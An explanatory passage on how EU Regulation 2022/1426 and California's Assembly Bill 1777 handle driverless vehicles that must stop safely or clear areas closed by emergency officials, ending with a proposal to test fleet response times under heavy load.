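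A robotaxi has no driver who can take over when it can't continue. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, require a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle brings itself to a safe stop. Manufacturers still have to decide much of how the vehicle chooses whether to stop in its lane, on the shoulder or in a side street.

California's rules deal more directly with emergency services. From 1 July 2026, Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, requires companies whose cars run without a human operator on board to provide a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and a two-way voice link in each car. When officials send an electronic message that closes off an area, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area within two minutes.

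The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction, not to how long the cars take to leave. A car stuck at a dark junction, behind many others in the queue for help, could receive the instruction in time and still block a fire engine. A fleet test should therefore send the instruction while hundreds of cars are already waiting for help, and measure how long the last one takes to move out of the way.
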